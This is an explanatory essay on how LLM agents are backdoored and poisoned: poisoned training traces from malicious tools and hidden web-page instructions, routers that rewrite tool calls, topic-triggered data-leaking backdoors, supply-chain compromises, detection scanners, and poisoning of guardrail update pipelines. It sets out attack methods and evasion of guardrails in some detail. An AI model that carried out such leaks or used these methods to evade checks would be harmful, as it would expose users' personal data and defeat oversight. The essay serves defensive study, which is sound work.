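In the τ-Bench retail setting, Boisvert and colleagues gave the attacker control of a tool that looked like a compliance logger. Its output included an instruction to send the customer's personal details to a remote server. The disguise is good because people expect a logging tool to receive data, and a tool in a public registry could use it to steal data even without any training. In the WebArena setting, the attacker hid the instruction in a page's code. After fine-tuning the students, the researchers showed them the same instruction and counted how often they followed it.

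| | Retail agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Samples collected | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

As with bought traces, the students became much better at their tasks, so the retailer would have little reason to suspect anything. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agents barely helped. The better one cut attack success from about 92% to 85% in the web setting, and neither made any difference in the retail setting.

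### Why the filters let the traces through

The web traces had to pass two filters, both run by language models. The researchers collected the traces by following an existing method that doesn't set tasks in advance. Hundreds of explorer agents with different assigned personalities browse websites. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another model reads a summary of what an explorer has done and writes a goal that would explain it. A third model then scores whether the steps make sense for that goal, and only traces with high scores go into the training set.

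All 1,242 poisoned samples got past both models. The filters check whether a trace is a coherent attempt at some task, and an extra call that sends the user's goal to an attacker's server does not make the rest of the trace incoherent. The labelling model writes the goal after the explorer has acted, which may help the attacker, because the model's task is to produce a goal that fits whatever the explorer did.

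Boisvert and colleagues then screened the data with the same four guardrails that had failed on directly poisoned traces. One of them, AprielGuard, did much better this time, flagging 69.3% of the poisoned web samples and none of the clean ones, presumably because the traces now contained an injected instruction to detect. That still leaves about 380 poisoned samples (the researchers put it at 372), which is between the two thresholds from the direct attack (225 and 454). The remaining samples would probably do some damage, but how much is uncertain because the researchers did not retrain a student on them.

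In the retail setting, GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the best detection rate, 20.8%, counting only flags on the right turn. Removing the traces it detected would leave 158 poisoned traces, well above the 100 that were enough in the direct attack. Discarding every trace with any flag might leave only about 80 poisoned traces, but would again remove half of the retailer's good data.

The other two guardrails caught nothing in either setting. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instruction misled the guardrails too. That may be right, but both had caught 1% or less of the directly poisoned data, so their detection rates could hardly have fallen further.

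### Is this only prompt injection?

Fine-tuning made the students far more likely to obey the instruction hidden in web pages. Before fine-tuning, they obeyed the same instruction in 17% and 41% of tasks, as the table shows, so the well-known tendency of agents to obey hidden instructions explains only part of the result. The weakness also stays in the student's weights after the retailer has removed the bad tool.

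Some of the increase may come from the student learning to use a browser. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that can barely operate a browser will also fail to carry out some of the attacker's instructions. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would be a fairer comparison.

The sceptic is also right that the attacker had to show the student the injected instruction again, because in these tests that instruction was itself the trigger. The formula above treats t and j as separate, which suggests that a harmless phrase might work as the trigger, as it did in direct poisoning, but none of the environment-poisoning tests used such a phrase alone.

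Because the instruction is visible, the curator should be able to find many of these traces by searching the tool outputs for text that tells an agent what to do. The curator should discard each trace entirely. Deleting only the instruction would be a serious mistake, because the malicious call would then follow a normal observation, and the student would learn to make it without being told to.

### Why a router can read and rewrite everything

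Interference at the router leaves no such instruction behind. TLS encryption normally protects web traffic between two endpoints, and when an agent uses a router, the router is the endpoint it connects to. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. In between, it holds the prompt, the tool outputs and any passwords in them as plain text.

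The response comes back the same way. A tool call is a short piece of structured text, so the router can change a recipient or a web address and still return a valid call. The agent receives the altered call over an encrypted connection from the service it contacted, so no security check fails.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) connected four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) to a router that tampered with the model's responses. The crudest attack replaced the whole response. A subtler one kept the model's own tool calls and added another, and a third also rewrote the explanation to match the added call. Without extra safeguards, none of the agents resisted any of the attacks. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed the responses helped only partly.

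The rewritten explanations are the most worrying result for anyone who trains on logs. A reviewer can often spot a bad trace because what the agent wrote doesn't match what it did, but a rewritten explanation matches the action, and both appear in the log as coming from the model.

### What 428 routers did

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) checked whether real routers do this. They bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the team opened an account on each router, connected an agent in a sealed environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network traffic and file changes.

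Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as canaries, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. Paying for access therefore did not guarantee safety, though one case of code injection among 28 paid routers is too little evidence to tell whether paid services are safer.

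Two of the nine hid their attacks. Crosley reports that one behaved normally for the first 50 requests, while the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking the user, and only on projects in two programming languages. A retailer testing a router with a dozen requests would miss both. Some of the routers that seemed harmless may have had triggers that the researchers never hit, so nine is a minimum. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the malicious share of about 2% can't be generalized to all routers.

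A trustworthy router can also pass traffic to a malicious one. Crosley repeats an example from the study in which a developer buys access from a reseller, who buys from an aggregator, who uses a large routing service to reach the provider. The developer chose only the reseller. To see how such chains form, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began to flow through them. They saw 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions, and 401 of those sessions approved tool calls automatically.

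Altered tool calls are a real problem on live services. No case of a poisoned training log has been publicly confirmed, and Boisvert and colleagues ran all of their experiments in synthetic environments. If I were the retailer, the lack of reports would not reassure me much, because an ordinary log contains only the version of the call that the router returned, and nobody can find the change without the original.

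A router that reads every request could add a call that sends a customer's record away only when the record contains a particular phrase. The log would then accumulate the same kind of traces that a malicious supplier would sell. No published study seems to have trained an agent on traces altered by a router, but the agent could not distinguish them from directly poisoned ones.

### Checks at the agent's end

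Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a router's customers can use on their own. Crosley reports the figures, which all come from synthetic data. The first defence blocks any command that downloads from an unlisted domain or installs an unlisted package. It stopped every ordinary attack and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands, but it stopped no attacks in which the attacker knew about the rule and put the malicious code on a permitted domain. The second scores each tool call for suspicious features. It caught 89% of plain rewrites and about half of the disguised ones, with a false positive rate of 6.7%.

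The third is a log of every request and response that also records the router's address and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but it may be the most useful of the three for someone who trains on the traffic, because they can use it to remove every trace that passed through a router later found to be malicious. At about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, a log of 4,000 traces with ten calls each would take up only about 50 megabytes.

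None of this proves that a call came from the model. The provider could prove it by signing each response, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. Liu and colleagues propose this, and Crosley reports finding no major provider that does it. A signature would suit training logs well because the retailer could store it with the trace and check it months later. But it wouldn't show that the teacher's judgement was sound, because if a web page tricked the teacher into leaking data, the provider would still sign the call.

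### Sealing the router in hardware

Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that works without the provider's help. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so strictly that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The process goes as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of a small relay program, with a hash of the finished program, in a public log.
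2. The customer inspects the code, builds the program independently and confirms that the hash is the same.
3. The operator runs the relay in an enclave. Before each session, the hardware signs a statement giving the hash of the program that is running and tying it to that connection.
4. The customer's software checks the statement and sends nothing if the hash is wrong.
5. The relay forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the response unchanged.

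The operator can still choose accounts and send bills, but cannot read or edit the messages. In the tests, rewritten calls, swapped software packages, hidden triggers and stolen secrets all worked against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 for the same program outside an enclave. It added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request, which is still small next to a model call of about a second.

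The second step is the weak point, because the hardware shows which program is running but the customer must decide whether to trust it. Xie and colleagues kept the relay to 851 lines to make inspection realistic. When they planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, an encouraging result from a very small test. A customer who does not want to rebuild each version can accept any version with a trusted signature, but then a thief with the signing key could supply a malicious relay.

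The design also has acknowledged limits. It assumes an honest provider and does not cover physical attacks on the chip. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, and an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from those.

For training logs, AEGIS closes the gap in the second row of the table at the start of this section but does little about the other two. It will deliver a poisoned tool output to the teacher unchanged. It stores no message contents, so the retailer has to keep and protect its own log. It protects a live session but doesn't produce a receipt to file with the trace, although Xie and colleagues note that a customer could add one.

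A retailer that is only collecting traces has the simpler option of connecting the teacher directly to the provider instead of through a router. Routers switch between models, balance load and combine billing, but a batch job that runs for a few days with one teacher can do without most of these features.

### From a security scanner to a data vendor

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM itself, by a route that began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a mistake in the project's automation in late February and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also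 moved 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion component to malicious code, so companies that requested an old, trusted version by its label received the new code. The normal scan still ran after the malware, so the output looked right.

LiteLLM used Trivy to check its releases. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), its chief executive, Dholakia, and technology chief, Jaff, list three mistakes that let the attackers in: LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, it ran Trivy in the same environment as everything else, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, and a second one soon after. Both versions searched the computers that installed them for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent these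 to the attackers. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to the same compromise of Trivy.

The first-hand accounts disagree about how long this lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because its service recorded both the upload and the quarantine. LiteLLM also told users to check anything they had installed before 16:00 UTC, which is well outside the 40 minutes it reported.

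On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the victims included Mercor, which supplies training data to major AI companies. Mercor confirmed the breach within about a week of the attack. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had finished its investigation and found that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and had a very limited impact on customer information.

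The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* describes samples that the group posted, including internal messages and videos of contractors working with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed that the samples were authentic or how much data the group had taken. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to the same article, which cites Wired.

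Estimates of the wider damage need similar care. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines in an AI-written summary. In *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Ofonagoro (2026) writes more cautiously that the malicious releases "may have exposed" credentials at that many organisations.

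The confirmed harm is theft. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that whoever controls a router could rewrite every call passing through it, but there is no public evidence that these attackers rewrote any calls or altered Mercor's training data. In its June update, Mercor described the information affected by the breach but did not discuss whether anyone had edited it. A customer of a breached vendor should ask about edits directly, because stolen passwords may let a thief change files as well as copy them.

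PyPI recommends a lock file, which fixes the hash of every package as well as its version number, and a "cooldown" that refuses any package less than, say, three days old. Either would have kept the malicious LiteLLM releases away from a company that already had a clean version. The cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to override it. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases again in October 2026, with the help of a key that LiteLLM had exposed in May and never revoked.

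The same idea works for the log. The retailer's software can compute a hash of each step as it happens and send it to a separate store that neither the router nor the log's administrators can edit. Before fine-tuning, the curator recomputes the hashes and rejects any trace whose hashes don't match the stored ones. This detects changes made to the log with a stolen password. It cannot detect a call that the router changed before the retailer's software received it, because the first hash would be computed from the altered call.

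## Checking a model that someone else trained

Further training on its own well-checked traces does not protect a retailer that starts from a poisoned model, because a backdoor in the model can survive that training. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, plant a backdoor in its weights and upload the result to a public repository as an improved version for a retailer to download.

Training on the retailer's traces usually won't remove the backdoor, for the same reason that clean data does not dilute poison. None of the traces contains the trigger, so they don't teach the model to behave differently when it appears. The training can still change the triggered behavior, but only as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights with and without the trigger.

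Boisvert and colleagues measured this side effect by continuing to train heavily poisoned models on clean data. The poisoning rate was 50% for the retail agent and 25% for the web agent. The retail agent got 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples, of which 70 were airline conversations and the rest general examples of tool use. On airline tasks with the trigger, its attack success rate stayed above 90%. The web agent trained on clean traces from the collection the researchers had earlier poisoned, and its attack success rate stayed at 100%. Task success improved at first in both settings.

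The clean-up training in the retail test was rather mild, with a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor and two passes over the data instead of five. The web result is stronger evidence because the learning rates there were in the same range for all experiments. Both models had also been trained on far more poisoned traces than the 100 that are enough for a working backdoor, and a backdoor planted with fewer traces might fade sooner.

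### Why rewarding finished tasks leaves the leak alone

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, receives a reward and shifts towards whatever scored well. Boisvert and colleagues used a common method called GRPO. It runs the same task several times and gives run i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is 1 if the run completed the task and 0 if it did not. Training makes the actions in runs with a positive score more likely and those in runs with a negative score less likely.

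After three passes of training on 200 clean retail tasks, the retail agent with 5% poison had a task success rate of 45.3%, up from 35.4%. Its attack success rate was 99.6%, down from 99.7%.

None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the training had no leaks to penalise. Including the trigger would not have helped much. Suppose the agent handles one order eight times, completes it every time, and sends the customer's record to a stranger in four of the runs. Every reward is 1, so every score is zero and the weights don't change. If the leaking runs completed the order slightly more often than the others, training would strengthen the leak. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that future work try a separate reward for each step, which could in principle penalise the extra call, but someone would still have to recognise the bad step.

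Reinforcement learning can also introduce poison. Developers often save time by letting an agent practise against other agents that they have downloaded. *Fox in the Henhouse*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a malicious practice partner that plants a backdoor through its play alone, by subtly reinforcing bad habits in the agent that is learning. The attacker never touches the victim's weights or rewards. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the attack success rate peaked above 90% and the victim's total reward fell by 80%.

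The harm in that case is lost performance, which is easier to notice than a data leak. The nearest equivalent for the retailer would be a simulated customer, since support agents are often trained with a second language model in that role. Whether a poisoned simulated customer could train an agent to leak data is an open question.

### When the trigger is an ordinary topic

The backdoors so far have needed a particular phrase or date. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built one called Back-Reveal that responds to a subject people ask about anyway. It works in five stages:

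1. The attacker picks a group of users, such as livestreamers or people caring for a relative with dementia, and fine-tunes an open model to help them. The training data teaches the model to leak whenever a question contains a certain combination of one to five everyday terms from the field.
2. A user downloads the model and connects it to a web search tool and to session memory, which holds details such as name, location and email address.
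3. A question on the chosen topic arrives, and the agent reads the session memory as if it were looking up helpful context.
4. The agent runs a genuine search and, in the same step, sends a second request to the attacker's server, which poses as a documentation site. The user's details travel inside the web address, in encoded form.
5. The server returns a useful answer that hints at further details, so the agent asks the user for them. The answer also contains terms that set the backdoor off again on the next turn.

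Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in three fields. The backdoor activated on 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions and on 0.1% to 1.2% of general-purpose questions, where single-word triggers had the highest rates. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. Zhang and Pei used 125,000 triggered examples per field, so the attack is practical for a model publisher but not for someone who can add only a hundred traces.

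The low false-activation rate was measured on general questions, but customers who ask about the chosen topic will trigger the backdoor regularly. This makes it more harmful but also easier to find. A tester who tries a few realistic questions from the right field will probably trigger it, and the tool log will then show a memory lookup followed by a request to an unfamiliar server.

The multi-turn figures are estimates. Zhang and Pei multiplied the activation rate by the share of the server's answers that got past search-ranking models and content filters, which was between 81% and 89%. They assumed that each successful turn leaks two new details. They estimate that the attacker collects about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns if the user always keeps talking, but only 0.8 if the chance of the conversation continuing usefully is 25% per turn. The 7.8 figure looks too high, because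 the formula they print gives only about 5.2 to 6.5 details with the measured rates.

Back-Reveal also needs an agent that can read stored personal data and contact any server. Zhang and Pei consider this combination common among people who run open models themselves. Limiting the agent to a list of permitted servers would block the request.

### What performance tests miss

Most buyers choose a model by its test scores, and a backdoor can leave those scores almost unchanged. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their credential-stealing models on 18 benchmarks. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter versions averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model, and gained 16 to 18 points on a set of hard science questions. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter versions lost about six points on average, but a buyer would have trouble telling that loss from an ordinary side effect of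 fine-tuning.

Safety benchmarks also failed to reveal the poisoning. Pallakonda and colleagues compared the poisoned models with a model they had trained in the same way on only the clean half of the data. The two 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other on a truthfulness test, and the poisoned models scored higher on a test of needless refusals. A benchmark measures average behaviour on ordinary questions, where the poisoned model follows its normal policy.

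Some backdoors do show up in ordinary tests. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some scored very differently from normal on a truthfulness test, and the poisoned models also tended to be easy to jailbreak (talk into giving harmful answers) without the real trigger. The backdoors mostly attacked the models' refusals and tone, which may be why they also affected behavior when the trigger was absent. An odd score is therefore a good reason to choose a different model, but a normal score is no evidence that a model is clean.

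### Comparing weights

If the publisher names the original model, a buyer can look at what fine-tuning changed. A detector called Watch the Weights subtracts one set of weights from the other,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original,

and finds the few directions in which the change is strongest. It then runs harmless tasks through the model and records how far the model's activations, its internal numbers while it processes text, normally point in those directions. Later tasks that fall outside this range raise an alarm.

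Boisvert and colleagues tested the detector on their poisoned base models. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in the tool-use setting and 100% in the web setting, so its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless tasks.

They blame the examples of normal behaviour, which in the tool-use setting came mostly from a general dataset, so legitimate airline tasks looked strange. That explanation is less convincing for the web agent, because its 10,000 normal traces came from the same set of websites as the test tasks. A retailer with a large archive of its own conversations might get a better result, but it would have to be sure that the archive was clean.

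Pallakonda and colleagues instead measured how far the weights had moved in total. The largest shift in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model was 2.2 times that in its cleanly trained counterpart, and the ratio for the 8-billion-parameter model was about 1.5. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one (0.0280 against 0.0067), so the measure is useless without a clean model trained by the same recipe. An ordinary buyer cannot produce one, though a large model repository might be able to if publishers described their recipes honestly.

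### Getting the trigger out of the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data. In the backdoored models that the team examined, the poisoned examples were the ones that came out most readily. The scanner has four steps:

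1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, with 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often writes out its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches this output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts those strings into candidate triggers, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss.
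4. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks on more prompts whether any of them really changes what the model does.

The loss in the third step is the average over the prompts of

γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the team chose. L_attn is low when the model processes the rest of the prompt with little reference to the candidate, as if the two were separate. L_ent is low when the output becomes nearly predetermined, and L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. A real trigger tends to do all three.

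The team tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these models (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It does not need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time.

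Two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same models. BAIT works only if the backdoor has a fixed output, and ICLScan requires knowing the malicious behaviour in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method still needs some of this knowledge, although they say it needs none. In its fourth step, they looked for repeated text in one case and ran a program that detects insecure code in the other. To find a data leak, a buyer would have to give the model tools during the scan and count suspicious calls, a test that the published results do not include.

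It is also unclear how reliably models memorise their poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such memorisation in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. Back-Reveal could also be a hard case, because its terms can appear anywhere in a question and may never form a recurring string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so a retailer that rents its model through an API cannot use it.

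A buyer who knows which behaviour to fear could try many possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues put about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger in the list. For a two-token trigger, the same list would give 576 million ordered pairs to test. Searches that adjust a string step by step towards the bad behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

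### Looking for the behaviour without the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the search by training a clean model to imitate the suspect. They feed both models about 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjust the clean one until its activations match. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger, so it does not learn the backdoor. They then run new prompts through both and calculate

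s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x) − h′_l(x)‖,

where h_l and h′_l are the activations of the two models at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something its imitator did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked them. For most of the backdoors they tried, the relevant groups ranked far higher than chance would predict, and prompts that were only close to the trigger often scored high too. The gap was narrow for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, so the method may work less well on triggers made of several terms. The buyer also needs a model that is certainly clean and a set of prompts that comes near the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

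The most practical test for a retailer worried about leaks may be what Pallakonda and colleagues call high-temperature probing. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At normal settings, their poisoned models made the malicious call on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests. The rate rose to between 1.0% and 2.5% at a temperature of 1.5, and to between 2.1% and 4.1% at 2.0. The cleanly trained model never made the call in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 1%, a buyer who runs 300 ordinary requests in a sealed environment has about a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

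The attacker can make this harder. A round of reinforcement learning that penalised untriggered calls roughly halved how often the smaller model made them at a temperature of 1.5. Pallakonda and colleagues also recognised the call because they had planted it, whereas a buyer would have to pick it out from whatever else the model does at that temperature. They tested only one malicious command and one trigger. Since that trigger was a date, changing the system date in a few test runs would have exposed it with even less effort. Buyers should vary the date, region and account type in their tests anyway.

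Other detectors identify when a backdoor becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations, detected imminent bad behaviour almost perfectly in models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. Some of these classifiers were trained without any examples of the trigger. However, they monitor a running model, so they can reveal a backdoor before purchase only if a test happens to contain the trigger.

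A buyer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the internal features that best detect a trigger do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, although switching off certain other features can suppress it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of training that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. A retailer that finds a backdoor is better off choosing another model than trying to repair the one it has.

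### How much a clean result is worth

| Check | What the buyer must have or know |
|---|---|
| Performance tests | Access to the model |
| Watch the Weights | Both sets of weights and a clean sample of the buyer's own tasks |
| Total weight movement | The original weights and a clean model trained by the same recipe |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and a way to recognise the bad behaviour |
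| Trying tokens one by one | The bad behaviour and a list that contains the trigger |
| Matching activations | The weights, a clean model and prompts close to the trigger |
| High-temperature probing | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call |

The value of a clean result depends on how often the check would have found the backdoor that the buyer fears. If p is the buyer's initial estimate that the model has a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the estimate after a clean result is

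p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose the retailer starts with a 5% estimate that the model has a backdoor, then runs Microsoft's scanner. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, its detection rate for those that output a fixed sentence, and gives no false positives, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. But the retailer is worried about a backdoor that makes a hidden tool call. If the scanner found only one in five of those, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 4%. Nobody has published the detection rate for hidden tool calls, so a clean scan alone is not enough reason for the retailer to treat the model as safe.

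A clean result applies only to the file that the buyer scanned. Many people run compressed copies of popular models, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes the copy could add a backdoor. Scanning the weights does not check the chat template that comes with them. A valid signature shows who published a file but does not show how the model was trained.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger, so a model could pass every test on arrival and become dangerous when the retailer trains it. The retailer should therefore repeat the scan on the finished agent, with its own tools connected and someone reading the tool calls.

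## Updating guardrails without training them on an attacker's examples

A retailer that cannot be sure its model has not been poisoned will rely more on its guardrail, which goes out of date quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at the security company Sangfor. Attackers disguised familiar harmful requests in new forms, such as classical Chinese, and customers noticed whole subjects, such as help with gambling, that nobody had trained the guardrail to catch. On one new category of misinformation, the guardrail's F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and is 100 at best, rose from about 22 to 99 after an update. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat and handled three or four a month.

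Frequent updates are therefore necessary, but each one gives somebody a chance to change what the guardrail blocks.

### What an update can change

A guardrail typically gives each item a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. An update can change how the guardrail calculates the score, where the threshold is, or which items skip the check.

| Part of the update | Who can alter it | What a bad change can do |
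|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The data team, and anyone whose attack the team collects | Teach the guardrail to block harmless work or miss attacks |
| Rules or policy text | The guardrail team, and sometimes users who report errors | Permit or forbid a whole type of request |
| Threshold | An engineer, or an automatic calibration | Make every check looser or stricter |
| Exception list | Staff who grant exemptions | Let chosen users or topics skip the check |
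| Software package | Its maintainers, or a thief with their credentials | Run any code where the guardrail runs |

A guardrail's training examples are its most exposed part, because outsiders write many of them. Rules can also be exposed to outsiders. *LiSA* (2026) leaves its base guardrail unchanged but periodically updates a store of policies from corrections that users report. It applies a broad policy only when that policy has enough support. This should help against honest mistakes, but several people filing the same false report might look like strong support.

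### From one attack to a thousand examples

Real attacks are scarce, and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive, as *Fence* (2026) notes. Guardrail makers therefore ask language models to write more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, turned this into a method for dealing with jailbreaks:

1. The guardrail's owner finds an attack that got through.
2. A second language model reads the attack, summarises how it works and writes variants with other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each attack strategy.
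3. The owner fine-tunes the guardrail on the variants, labelled as attacks, together with ordinary queries labelled as harmless.
4. The owner adjusts the threshold so that the new guardrail refuses about as many queries as the old one did.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six attack strategies. With one example of each, the guardrail cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions. About 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the researchers used the full set of variants, compared with 12% when they only repeated the original examples.

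Anthropic has adopted the method. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company trained a classifier on variants of the older half of about 16,000 prompts from people trying to break its safeguards. Attack success on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, although deployment could take days longer.

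The variants also multiply the influence of whoever wrote the original attack. If R collected attacks produce S variants, each attack accounts for an average of

α = S / R

training items. With one example and 1,000 variants, α is 1,000. An attacker may not even need to submit anything, because Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks in its own traffic and on public forums. Peng and colleagues warned that people who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

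### Eighteen poisoned submissions

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guardrail, on 6,000 items. Half were harmless queries from real chatbot conversations, and the rest were variants of 900 collected attacks, 300 for each of three techniques.

The attacker controlled 18 of the 300 attacks for one technique and could not change the harmless data or the labels. The 300 attacks produced 1,000 variants, or about 3.33 per attack (α), so the attacker's 18 accounted for about 60 training items, or 1% of the total. The 1% share is an upper limit because the trick did not work every time.

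Each poisoned submission was a real attack that also contained an instruction for the model that writes the variants. When that model followed the instruction, it produced harmless text that the attacker had chosen, and the pipeline labelled that text as an attack. Checking whether submissions were real attacks would not have exposed the poisoned ones, because a judge model rated 97% of them as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

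Huang and colleagues first targeted the format of a query. They tested the guardrail on harmless exam questions from the benchmark that supplied the poison and on questions from another benchmark. Without poison, the guardrail wrongly blocked almost none of them.

| Targeted format | False positives in that format | Highest rate in another format | False positives in that format, other benchmark |
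|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 2.0% | 85.3% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 23.2% | 100% |
| JSON | 100% | 7.7% | 98.2% |
| HTML | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |
| YAML | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |

JSON and YAML are formats that programs use to exchange data, and many agents' tools return JSON. A retailer would notice within minutes if its guardrail suddenly blocked all JSON, but a block on something narrower could go unnoticed for much longer.

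Subjects were slightly harder to target. The false positive rate averaged 77.8% on the five targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others, though poison aimed at econometrics also affected related subjects such as machine learning. Among the targeted subjects, the rate was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high-school biology.

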